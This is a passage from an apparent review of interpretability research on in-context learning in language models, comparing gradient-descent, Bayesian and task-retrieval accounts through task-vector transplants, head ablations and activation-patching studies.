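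Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a fault in the similarity score. Dai and colleagues rescaled every attention output to length one before subtracting the original output, so part of the original remained in both of the changes being compared. With this rescaling, even two unrelated random changes, each √3 times as long as the original, score 0.25. Removing the rescaling lowered the smaller model's average score from 0.187 to 0.102.

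They also ran the comparison on untrained models with random weights. Such models can't learn in context, so a score that measures a learned optimiser should be lower for them. Over the five datasets in this comparison, the trained model averaged 0.086 and the untrained one 0.088. A corrected score for attention patterns was higher for the trained model (0.22 against 0.15), although not on every dataset.

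Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in structure. In a forward pass, each layer can depend only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a layer using gradients from later ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning in which each layer learns from its own prediction of the next token. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

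Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the language model LLaMA-7B. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order. Shuffling eight demonstrations changed the model's output probabilities, and changed them more than it changed the results of order-dependent fine-tuning methods. This rules out both exact batch gradient descent and exact Bayesian inference over tasks whose examples come in no particular order, so it favours neither account.

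Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations and compared its ten most likely next words with those of the prompted model. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. Fine-tuning on eight news articles gave 42% accuracy at naming the topic, and it took 512 articles to reach 69%. However, Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes over the examples, while Dai and colleagues trained for one. A single forward pass through a few dozen layers could hardly reproduce the effect of that much training, so a close match was unlikely.

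They also object that the construction of von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's key and query matrices zero, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker because the construction determines only certain products of matrices, so rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing the algorithm.

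These measurements are evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning on the model's own weights. In the claim about small transformers, the optimiser instead adjusts a small linear model held in the activations. Shen and colleagues looked for something similar by fine-tuning only the value matrices of one layer, but this also matched prompting poorly. They note that they could not try every subset of weights.

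### Rewriting a prompt as a weight update

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived an exact weight update without dropping softmax. Let *a* be the attention output at the query when the demonstrations are absent, and *a′* the output when they are present. Let *W* be the first weight matrix of the MLP that follows. Then the update

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

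has the same effect as the demonstrations, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a' - a) = Wa'$. (The full version also covers residual connections and several layers.) In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the network with the prompt and the network with updated weights agreed to about one part in a million.

That agreement was guaranteed, apart from rounding errors, because the equation holds for any *a* and *a′*, provided *a* isn't zero. It therefore applies to a network that retrieves stored tasks, to one that computes a posterior and to one with random weights, and the prompt doesn't need to contain a task. Dherin and colleagues say this too, and stress that the network never computes the update.

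They also show that adding the demonstrations one at a time produces a series of updates in the form of gradient descent. This also follows from algebra, because for any weight change $G_i$, one can define the loss $L_i(W) = -\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W)/h$. Its gradient is $-G_i/h$, so a gradient step of size *h* adds exactly $G_i$. By this standard, even random changes to the weights are gradient descent. The claim that a network contains an optimiser therefore has content only if researchers name the loss in advance, such as the squared error on the demonstrations. The equation used by Dai and colleagues has the same limitation, since any sum of key–value products can be called a weight change.

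Dherin and colleagues ran a comparison that could have failed. They fine-tuned the MLP weights of a trained regression network on the demonstrations, and the test error fell in much the same way as with the implicit updates. The two sets of updates also pointed in similar directions. These results link the implicit updates to the regression task, but they can't single out gradient descent because the comparison included no rival learner, such as one that computes the posterior mean.

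Their exact update also differs for every query, whereas a single estimate of *w* should work for all of them. They therefore fitted one fixed update to as many as 100 queries and tested it on new ones, with the demonstrations removed from the prompt. In a one-layer transformer, the fixed update nearly reproduced the effect of the demonstrations once it was fitted to enough queries. Much of what that network takes from its prompt can therefore be stored in a form that doesn't depend on the query, as one would expect of a fitted estimate, a posterior or the index of a stored task.

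## What does transplanting a task vector into a language model show?

A task vector can make a language model perform a task without demonstrations in the prompt. The experimenter saves an internal state while the model reads demonstrations, then copies it into a run with only a query. All three accounts predict that this will work, so success mainly counts against mechanisms that never form a compact representation of the task. To learn more, researchers have examined what the vector contains, how the examples combine to produce it, and when it fails.

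### Moving "country to capital" into an empty prompt

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced the basic procedure. Suppose the task is to name capitals, and the source prompt is "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and saves the residual stream at the final arrow, after a middle layer, as the task vector. The experimenter then runs the model on the target prompt, "Kenya →", replaces the residual stream at its arrow with the task vector at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers finish. The model should answer "Nairobi" if the vector carries the task, or "Lima" if it carries the source prompt's answer.

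Peru is a dummy query, so the vector can't contain the answer to the real query. Because the target prompt has no demonstrations, later layers can't attend to any. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the source query, but this worked poorly.

All three accounts predict "Nairobi". A network that only compares the query with each demonstration, as in kernel regression, should do no better than it does on the bare query. The accuracies for country to capital in four of the models were:

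| Model | Bare query | Query with task vector | Query with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| LLaMA 7B | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| LLaMA 13B | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 21% | 76% | 82% |

Across 18 tasks and seven models, transplanted task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that demonstrations gave. Some tasks transferred badly, though. In Pythia 2.8B, English-to-Spanish translation was 76% accurate with demonstrations but 26% with the vector.

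Hendel and colleagues also left demonstrations of one task in the target prompt and inserted the vector for another. The output should follow the vector if later layers rely on the state at the arrow, but not if they attend to the demonstrations again. With demonstrations of the past tense and a vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. It followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time for two other pairs of tasks. All the answers were single tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the model would return to the demonstrated task partway through a longer answer.

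### Building the vector from attention heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, asked which components write the task into the stream. They first recorded each attention head's average output at the last token over many prompts for a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its saved average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer across many tasks. In GPT-J, they kept the best ten of 448 heads. The function vector for task *t* is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

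$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads, which attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. The experimenter adds $v_t$ to the stream about a third of the way through the network.

The predictions are the same as for Hendel and colleagues' transplant. Averaged over six tasks, adding the vector to a query without demonstrations raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream raised GPT-J's accuracy only to 9.5%, so selecting heads made a large difference. These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Adding the capitals vector changed GPT-J's continuation of "When you think of Netherlands," from tulips and windmills to Amsterdam.

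### A name, a summary or a rule?

The vector might hold the name of a stored task, a summary of the examples or a rule fitted to them. If it held only a name, different demonstrations of the same task should produce the same vector. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query. Each task's vectors formed a distinct cluster but were not identical. This is consistent with a summary, a fitted rule or a name with some irrelevant detail attached.

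Another approach is to pass the vector through the model's final readout, which turns it into a list of likely words. In LLaMA 13B, the top ten words for the capitals vector included "capital", "cities" and "Paris". In Pythia 12B, the list was mostly single letters and words like "the". To test whether function vectors work only by promoting such words, Todd and colleagues built a copy of each vector that matched its 100 most likely words. If they do, the copy should work as well as the original. For capitals, the copy reached 58.1% accuracy and the original 83.2%. For antonyms, the copy reached 4.8% and the original 48.2%, so the antonym vector must contain something besides its most likely words.

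Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", and suppose the task is to name the capital of the last country. Todd and colleagues built a vector for it from three simpler tasks:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

If task vectors were arbitrary names, adding them should not produce a vector for a combined task, but it should if they have separate parts for choosing an item and transforming it. In GPT-J, the sum gave 60% accuracy on the combined task, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from that task and 32% for ten demonstrations. For translating the last word into French, however, the sum gave 6% and demonstrations gave 45%. For at least some tasks, then, the representation has more structure than a name.

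A function vector doesn't have to come from examples either. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extends the extraction procedure to other prompts, such as instructions. A vector extracted from an instruction can't be a summary of demonstrations, although it may differ from the vector they produce.

### One blended demonstration

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration, formed by a weighted sum of the original ones. They derive this for transformers without softmax that learn linear rules $y = Wx$, where *y* is also a vector and each prompt has an arrow token between input and answer. The arrow's state becomes $(X\beta, Y\beta)$, where the columns of *X* and *Y* are the inputs and answers, and β holds the weights.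 One gradient step on that blended example gives

$$W' = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

A matrix of this form has rank one, which means that all its outputs are multiples of a single vector.

This should cause errors on two-way mappings. Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). A gradient step on the two separate examples gives the correct matrix, which swaps the coordinates. Adding the examples together first gives (1, 1) → (1, 1), and a gradient step on that sum maps the query (1, 0) to (1, 1), an even mixture of the right answer, (0, 1), and the query itself.

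Dong and colleagues tested this in LLaMA 7B with tasks such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". Their theory predicts that the vector will fail on most two-way tasks, except copying and mappings that resemble a change of sign, such as antonyms. Under hard retrieval of a stored "switch case" task, the vector should work whenever demonstrations do. The accuracies with ten demonstrations were:

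| Task | One way: demonstrations | One way: vector | Two ways: demonstrations | Two ways: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The model performs it perfectly from demonstrations, but a single vector doesn't transfer that ability. With the vector, the model produced the right letter in the wrong case about half the time.

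Another possible explanation is that the state at the arrow represents only the operation the source query needs. If the source prompt ends with "D", for example, the state may represent "make lower case". Transplanting it would then succeed on upper-case queries and fail on lower-case ones, giving about 50% overall. Separate scores for queries that match the source query's case and queries that don't would test this.

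The rank-one theory can't be the whole explanation for a language model either. A rank-one matrix can't turn France into Paris and Japan into Tokyo, because those answers are not multiples of one vector, yet task vectors work well for such mappings. The later layers must supply the capitals from the model's weights. In LLaMA 13B, a vector from ten demonstrations also worked much better than one real demonstration on linguistic tasks (85% against 56%), but about equally well on factual ones (69% against 70%). A blend of ten examples may be clearer than any one of them.

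In Dong and colleagues' small networks, the state at the arrow doesn't normally improve predictions. It holds a redundant copy of the examples, and this copy becomes useful when training randomly deletes tokens. A transplant could therefore succeed in such a network even though the network normally answers from the original examples.

### Small models with no list of named tasks

Task vectors might depend on the thousands of familiar relations in ordinary text. To test this, Yang, Lin and colleagues (*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025) trained three-layer transformers from scratch on six-dimensional linear regression. They drew each rule's weights from one of six overlapping clusters, so the possible rules formed a continuum. A task vector that can only pick out an item from a list could at best identify the cluster. A vector that encodes a fitted estimate, or the mean of a posterior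 over all possible rules, could also specify where in the cluster the rule lies.

Predictions made with the transplanted vector had a mean squared error of about 0.25, which is 21% of the baseline error of about 1.2 for predictions made without any information about the task. Knowing only the task's cluster would leave about 60% of the baseline error if the clusters are as wide as the paper states, or about 31% if they are narrow enough to produce the reported baseline. The vector therefore seems to carry more information than a choice among six stored rules, which counts against hard retrieval in this network. The result does not distinguish between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

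The vectors appeared when each answer directly followed its input and the prompt began with a placeholder token, but Yang and colleagues found no sign of them in the arrow format that works in language models. Even in the first format, the network did worse with the vector than with the demonstrations. The vectors were clearest in networks of moderate depth, just before extra examples stopped helping, and less distinct in deeper ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper network can approximate the least-squares answer in one pass and relies less on a stored description of the task. A network that succeeds on a regression prompt therefore may not have formed a compact task state.

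### How the examples add up

If a function vector summarises the demonstrations, it should be possible to trace it back to them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, did this for single prompts. They blocked the final token's attention to all the demonstrations except one and recorded the output of the function-vector heads. Repeating this for every demonstration gave a set of partial vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_n$. They then fitted

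$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

where *v* is the vector from the complete prompt. The weight $w_i$ depended on the position of the example, but was the same for all prompts in a batch.

As in the earlier test of removing one demonstration, Bayesian inference predicts such a sum if the examples are independent and the vector stores log-odds. A single gradient step should also produce one, but several steps should not. Under hard retrieval, any clear prompt for a task should give nearly the same vector, so partial vectors from one prompt should reconstruct another prompt's vector as well as they reconstruct the original prompt's.

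In Gemma 2 2B, with three to ten examples, the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average, and its cosine similarity with the real vector was at least 0.925. Injecting the sum into a bare query recovered most of the real vector's effect. With 20 examples, for instance, it gave 94% of the original accuracy on capitals.

In one control, Wang and colleagues scrambled the coordinates of the partial vectors, and the fit fell to about zero. In another, they used partial vectors from other prompts for the same task, and the sum often still explained 70–80% of the variance. Most of the good fit therefore reflects what all prompts for a task share, as hard retrieval predicts. The correct examples do improve the fit, but this could come from traces of particular words that have no effect on the task. Injecting the mismatched sums as well would show whether the difference matters.

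Some additivity is also unavoidable, because an attention head's output is a weighted sum of values. The result is informative only because removing the other examples could have changed the attention weights in complicated ways.

Ambiguous examples test the accounts better. If the task is to give the past tense, "let → let" fits both this task and copying, while "make → made" fits only the past tense. By Bayes' rule, the first example should hardly change the log-odds between the two tasks, and the second should change them a lot. A gradient step can give the same pattern if the initial estimate is copying, because "let → let" then leaves no error to correct. If the estimate starts at zero, both examples should change it.

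With two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones. They did so even when Wang and colleagues prevented the examples from attending to each other, so part of the preference comes from each example alone. Letting the examples interact strengthened the preference, raising the share of attention on the three clear examples from 32% to 61% in one ten-example test. In a five-example test, the fitted weights were 0.39 and 0.50 for the two clear examples and 0.21, 0.07 and −0.01 for the others.

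This interaction departs from both simple predictions, in which each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the prompt. It might still help with Bayesian inference, since earlier examples can show which tasks are plausible and therefore which later examples are informative. However, the vector is closer to a weighted average than to a running total, because attention weights sum to one. Under Bayesian inference, ten equally clear examples should give much larger log-odds than one, but averaging them could produce the same vector as a single example.

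The pattern also differs from the usual one-layer construction of gradient descent, where an example's weight depends on how similar its input is to the query. To test what guides attention, Wang and colleagues computed the final token's attention query from prompts in which they replaced either the demonstrations or the query word. In most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations damaged the function vector more. The main exception was capitalisation, where replacing the query word did more damage. So for most of these tasks, the heads select examples that identify the task rather than those that resemble the query.

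### When the task is not in one place

Whether a transplant works depends on which token the experimenter takes the state from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, compared several tokens in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion weights. Each example in the prompt marked its question with "Q:" and its answer with "A:". Transplants worked well from the colon just before an answer but mostly failed from the other formatting tokens, which is evidence against the model maintaining one usable task state as it reads. A linear probe could still identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt.

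Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from zero to 32. Bayesian inference and learned optimisation both predict that the vector should improve with more examples. Hard retrieval predicts no further improvement once the model has selected the right task, although an average over many prompts could still rise gradually as the model selects it on more of them. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples worked better, improving roughly as the model's accuracy on the prompts themselves did.

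The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models became much better at these tasks with more examples, but a vector from a 32-example prompt recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking a changing state, which a single vector may not capture or reactivate. They also report that tasks with several steps rely on representations spread over more tokens, and that a vector's influence fades when the answer moves to an independent subtask. The failed single-position transplants in Llama-3.2-3B, described earlier, also suggest that one vector is not always enough.

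### Steering where direct read-out fails

A vector can trigger the right answer without resembling it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's final readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer. It tested 12 tasks in each of six models. Each function vector was the average state with 15 demonstrations minus the average state with none.

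In ten of the 72 cases, steering succeeded although the lens could not find the answer at any layer of the unsteered model. If steering only amplified an answer that was already readable, it should have failed in these cases. The lens found the answer but steering failed in only three cases. The threshold for successful steering was 10% accuracy, and the lens counted as finding an answer if it ranked it among the ten most likely tokens. A small neural-network probe found the answer in five of the ten cases that the lens missed but steering got right, so the information was sometimes there in a form that the lens could not read. No decoder found the answer in the other five.

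When Nadaf passed the vectors through the readout, even those with over 90% steering accuracy gave incoherent words. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. This is strong evidence that the vectors start a computation instead of supplying its result. Each vector could still be an index, a posterior or an estimate of the task.

Steering also worked best on tasks the model could already do to some extent without demonstrations, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. Nadaf infers that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. The task-retrieval account predicts this correlation, but so does any account in which the later layers need stored knowledge to carry out the task.

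### Which accounts survive the transplant?

After a transplant into "Kenya →", the prompt has no demonstrations to compare with the query or copy from, so pure kernel regression and induction heads can't explain these results. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction of gradient descent can't explain them either. No token in it ever holds *w*, and the query token stores only the prediction for its own query, so a transplant would carry over the answer for Peru. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues, which writes *w* into the residual stream, remains possible. A posterior over tasks and an index of a stored task also remain possible.

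These exclusions apply only to the tasks where the transplant works, and even there they concern only what the state can do by itself. A model reading ordinary demonstrations may use the task vector alongside direct comparison, as the letter-case and counting tasks suggest. Removing the heads that write the vector tests whether the model needs it (see "Do language models recognise tasks and learn new mappings with different parts?").

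The choice of tasks also favours the retrieval account. A prompt listing three other countries and their capitals doesn't contain the fact that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, so on every account that fact must already be in the weights. If the model fits anything to the examples, it fits an estimate of which known relation applies, which is hard to distinguish from soft retrieval. Small transformers trained on a known set of tasks allow a sharper test, because the experimenter can check whether their task vectors are mixed in proportion to the tasks' posterior probabilities.

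## Do language models recognise tasks and learn new mappings with different parts?

To find out what a model needs when its prompt contains demonstrations, researchers remove parts of it and see which abilities survive.

In the earlier example, the demonstrations label good reviews "@" and bad ones "#". Under pure retrieval, a model needs only a part that recognises the task, so even an intact model should fail here because pretraining stored no such pairing. Under learned optimisation, it needs a part that binds these inputs to these answers, and a general learner should use the same part for many tasks. The Bayesian account requires information about both the task and the mapping, but one component or several could supply it. A model might also copy answers from similar examples without representing the task, which would make induction heads essential.

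### The early case for induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might produce most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th. This captures how much a longer context helps with prediction in general, and the text doesn't need to contain demonstrations.

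A one-layer transformer normally can't form induction heads, because an earlier layer has to copy each token's identity forward. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token. One-layer models then showed the improvement in in-context learning, as expected if induction heads drive it. In small models without MLPs, removing induction heads eliminated almost all the benefit of a longer context, most of which would have survived if other mechanisms had produced it.

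The evidence for large models was weaker because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them and relied on correlations and examples. One head in a 40-layer model copied random sequences, as induction heads do, but also matched categories. Given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", it directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Such a head could support a form of kernel regression without a separate representation of the task.

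### Removing induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To score induction, they showed each model 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next. For function vectors, they used Todd and colleagues' shuffled-answer score.

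The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. However, function-vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and vice versa, so ablating one group could remove some of the other's function. To reduce this problem, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and did the same in reverse.

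They replaced between 1% and 20% of heads with their average outputs, or about 10 to 200 heads in a model with 1,024. They tested the models with ten demonstrations per prompt on 19 tasks that had not been used to select the function-vector heads. Replacing induction heads should harm performance most if models mainly copy from matching examples, while replacing function-vector heads should harm it most if models rely on a compact task state, as all three accounts allow.

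Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Without the exclusion rule, ablating induction heads also lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads. With the rule, ablating induction heads in models above one billion weights did about as much harm as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. (Yin and Steinhardt plot these drops in accuracy but don't print the values.) In the 70-million-weight model, ablating function-vector heads and ablating induction heads had similar effects.

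The results were different for loss at the 500th token relative to the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from measuring two different abilities.

The comparison still favours function-vector heads in one respect, because their score measures an effect on answers to prompts with demonstrations, much as the final test does. The induction score only describes attention on random text. The exclusion rule also leaves heads that do both jobs intact, so the comparison can't show that copying is unimportant in those heads. Many of the tasks, such as naming capitals, don't require learning a new mapping.

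The total effect of a group of heads can also hide opposing contributions. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found this in three Pythia models, using prompts that gave pairs of digits labelled A or B under a hidden rule, such as A when their sum exceeds 7. Removing heads that Wang calls "cancellers" raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, so not every candidate function-vector head helps convey the rule. In the smallest model, on one family of rules, removing the helpful heads lowered the log-probability margin for the right label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it almost unchanged. That model was right only 54.6% of the time before any heads were removed, so these heads may reveal little about successful learning. Some cancellers also supported correct answers on an antonym task.

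### Does training more induction create more dependence?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later fell, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop function vectors later. Accuracy on prompts with demonstrations began to rise when induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads can't explain the earliest gains unless weak versions of them were already contributing.

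*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested whether models must learn induction before they can learn in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. It suppressed induction during training by ignoring the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, but could still learn these tasks in context.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the opposite. They inserted spans of 20 random tokens, each followed by a copy, into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights. Other versions reversed the second span or mixed the two kinds. The insertions became rarer as training went on, and every model of a given size used the same amount of computation. If stronger induction activity means greater dependence, the models trained on copied spans should suffer most when their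 top induction heads are removed. The changes in accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations were:

| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| With copied spans | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| With reversed spans | −5.3% | −8.3% | −12.9% |
| With both kinds | −19.2% | −12.5% | −8.7% |

The models trained only on natural text lost the most accuracy at every size. In the two smaller sizes, the synthetic spans made induction activity appear in earlier layers, so a stronger induction signature did not bring greater dependence. At one billion weights, however, the natural-text model formed induction peaks first and had higher early peaks, so the model with the stronger signature also lost more. Results for the smallest models were also noisy, as removing random heads raised the natural-text model's accuracy by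 17%.

Sabry and Belz suggest that early training on copying creates redundant induction heads. Removing the strongest ones would then do little harm because others take over, even if the model still depends on induction overall. The synthetic spans also replaced some natural text, and losing that text may have changed what the models learned.

Architecture affects this dependence too. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared an ordinary 36-layer model with one that applied a block of layers twice and another that grew during training by duplicating layers. Removing induction heads hurt the two models that reused layers more than it hurt the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained important in them. This suggests that transformers don't all divide the work between the two kinds of head in the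 same way, so Yin and Steinhardt's ranking may not hold for every kind of language model.

### Choosing a label and choosing the right one

Pan and colleagues distinguished between recognising and learning a task by changing prompts. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) used this distinction to guide a search for attention heads in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They define recognition as identifying the set of possible labels, and learning as finding which label fits the query.

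Every word in a model's vocabulary has a readout vector, whose inner product with the final residual stream gives that word's logit. For a head with output *a*, let $P$ project onto the subspace spanned by the labels' readout vectors. The scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \lVert Pa \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y'}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert Pa \rVert}$$

where $u_{y^*}$ is the readout vector of the right label and $y'$ runs over the wrong ones. Suppose "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive". A head that outputs (3, 3, 1) promotes both labels equally. It scores 4.2 for recognition and 0 for learning. A head that outputs (1, −1, 4) scores only 1.4 for recognition, but 1.4 for learning, the highest possible value with these vectors. The recognition score ignores sign, so a head that suppressed both labels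 with (−3, −3, 1) would also get 4.2.

Yang and colleagues ablated the top 3% of attention heads of each kind, about 30 of the 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations per prompt. They recorded accuracy and how often the model answered with any of the prompt's labels. They predicted that removing recognition heads would lower both measures, while removing learning heads would leave the model guessing among the labels, with about 40% accuracy on average.

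Removing recognition heads cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of answers that were labels by only about 10%. This shows that a model can get worse at choosing the correct label while still mostly answering with a label.

The reverse is less clear, because an answer outside the label set always counts as wrong. If only 20% of answers are in the label set, accuracy can't exceed 20%, even if the model still prefers the right label to the wrong ones. A double dissociation would require showing that this preference remains. Part of the result is also unsurprising, because the scoring method selects heads by their direct effect on the label words, so removing those heads should make the words less likely.

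Two changes to the demonstrations tested the division further:

- **Shuffled text.** Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of each demonstration but kept its label. This leaves the label set intact and no mapping to learn, so removing learning heads should have little effect and removing recognition heads should still do damage. Both predictions held.
- **Replaced labels.** They changed labels such as "negative" and "positive" to "0" and "1". They expected the original recognition heads to matter less and the learning heads to matter as before, which is what happened.

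Replacing the sentiment labels with numbers comes closest to testing a new mapping. Removing learning heads still lowered accuracy, so the intact model must have been pairing at least some inputs with the right numbers. Retrieving complete tasks with their original labels can't explain that, though the model may still retrieve the idea of sentiment.

It is less certain that the learning heads do this binding. They attend mainly to the query, whereas recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels. A head that only detected that the query is a good review would matter for both sets of labels, even if other components learned which label to give it. Learning heads also differ considerably between datasets, while recognition heads overlap. If a single general mechanism did the learning, the same learning heads should be at work in every task.

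In another test, Yang and colleagues reversed the labels in the demonstrations and found that removing learning heads raised accuracy. It is unclear from their description whether they counted the original or the reversed labels as correct. The increase means that the heads had been promoting the prompt's new mapping if the original labels counted as correct, but the old mapping if the reversed labels did.

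Learning heads tend to come before recognition heads, and the model favours the right label over the wrong ones several layers before it favours labels over other words. This order also suggests that "recognition" has a narrow meaning here. The recognition heads may help the model express an answer in the prompt's vocabulary after earlier layers have identified the task.

Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads had much the same effect as removing recognition heads, which seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. But Yang and colleagues defined induction heads by their attention to the demonstrations' labels, not by their copying in random text, and removed them even when they also served another function.

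### Schema and binding

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, used activation patching to look for a similar division. A "schema" is the type of task, such as matching names to sports, and a "binding" is a particular pair, such as Tim and basketball. If models only retrieve known tasks, a patch should be able to transfer the schema, but there is no mechanism for transferring a new arbitrary binding. If models also learn new mappings, separate patches should be able to transfer the schema and the binding. A single Bayesian computation could also store the two kinds of information in different places.

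To transfer a schema, Kim copied the output of one late MLP at the end of a name-to-food prompt into a name-to-sport prompt. The probability of food words rose in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim copied the residual stream from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired him with tennis. In OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model, the patch at layer 22 made "basketball" the most likely answer in 62% of trials.

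Kim calls this a double dissociation, but the comparison is unequal. The schema patch replaced the output of one MLP, while the binding patch replaced the whole residual stream, which includes the contributions of earlier MLPs. The criteria also differed, since any shift towards food counted as a success for schemas, whereas a binding had to change the top answer. A fair test would apply both measures to both patches:

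| Measure | Patch one late MLP output | Patch the whole residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Probability shifts to the source's category | 100% | Not reported |
| Top answer becomes the source's answer | Not reported | 62% |

Without the missing results, we can't tell whether either patch transfers one kind of information without the other. Both patches are also late enough in the network that they could carry an answer instead of a task. An MLP output that promotes food words would pass the schema test even if it held no rule connecting names to foods. Replacing a nearly final state should usually transfer "basketball" too, although the remaining layers can still attend to "tennis" in the original demonstrations.

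A further control shows that the MLP output's effect depends on the category of the prompt it comes from. Patching in the output from another prompt of the same category preserved 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect on average, compared with 0.9% for a prompt of a different category. This rules out a general boost from any patch, but not a signal that merely favours sports words.

Kim also examined 11 failures of binding among 24 examples. In eight, the model gave an answer from the wrong demonstration, and it never gave the answer it usually gives when there are no demonstrations. This suggests that the model had trouble finding the right pair, not that prior knowledge overrode the demonstrations. The role of prior knowledge remains unclear because Kim reports the success rates inconsistently. One passage gives 83.3% for answers the model already favoured and 41.7% for unlikely ones, but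 another reverses the figures.

### One computation can have separable parts

Separate parts don't imply separate learning mechanisms. If *D* is the demonstrations and *x* the query, a Bayesian predictor can calculate

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_S P(S \mid D) \sum_f P(f \mid S, D)\, P(y \mid x, f)$$

where *S* is a possible set of labels and *f* is a possible mapping from inputs to those labels. One group of heads could compute the probabilities of the label sets and another those of the mappings.

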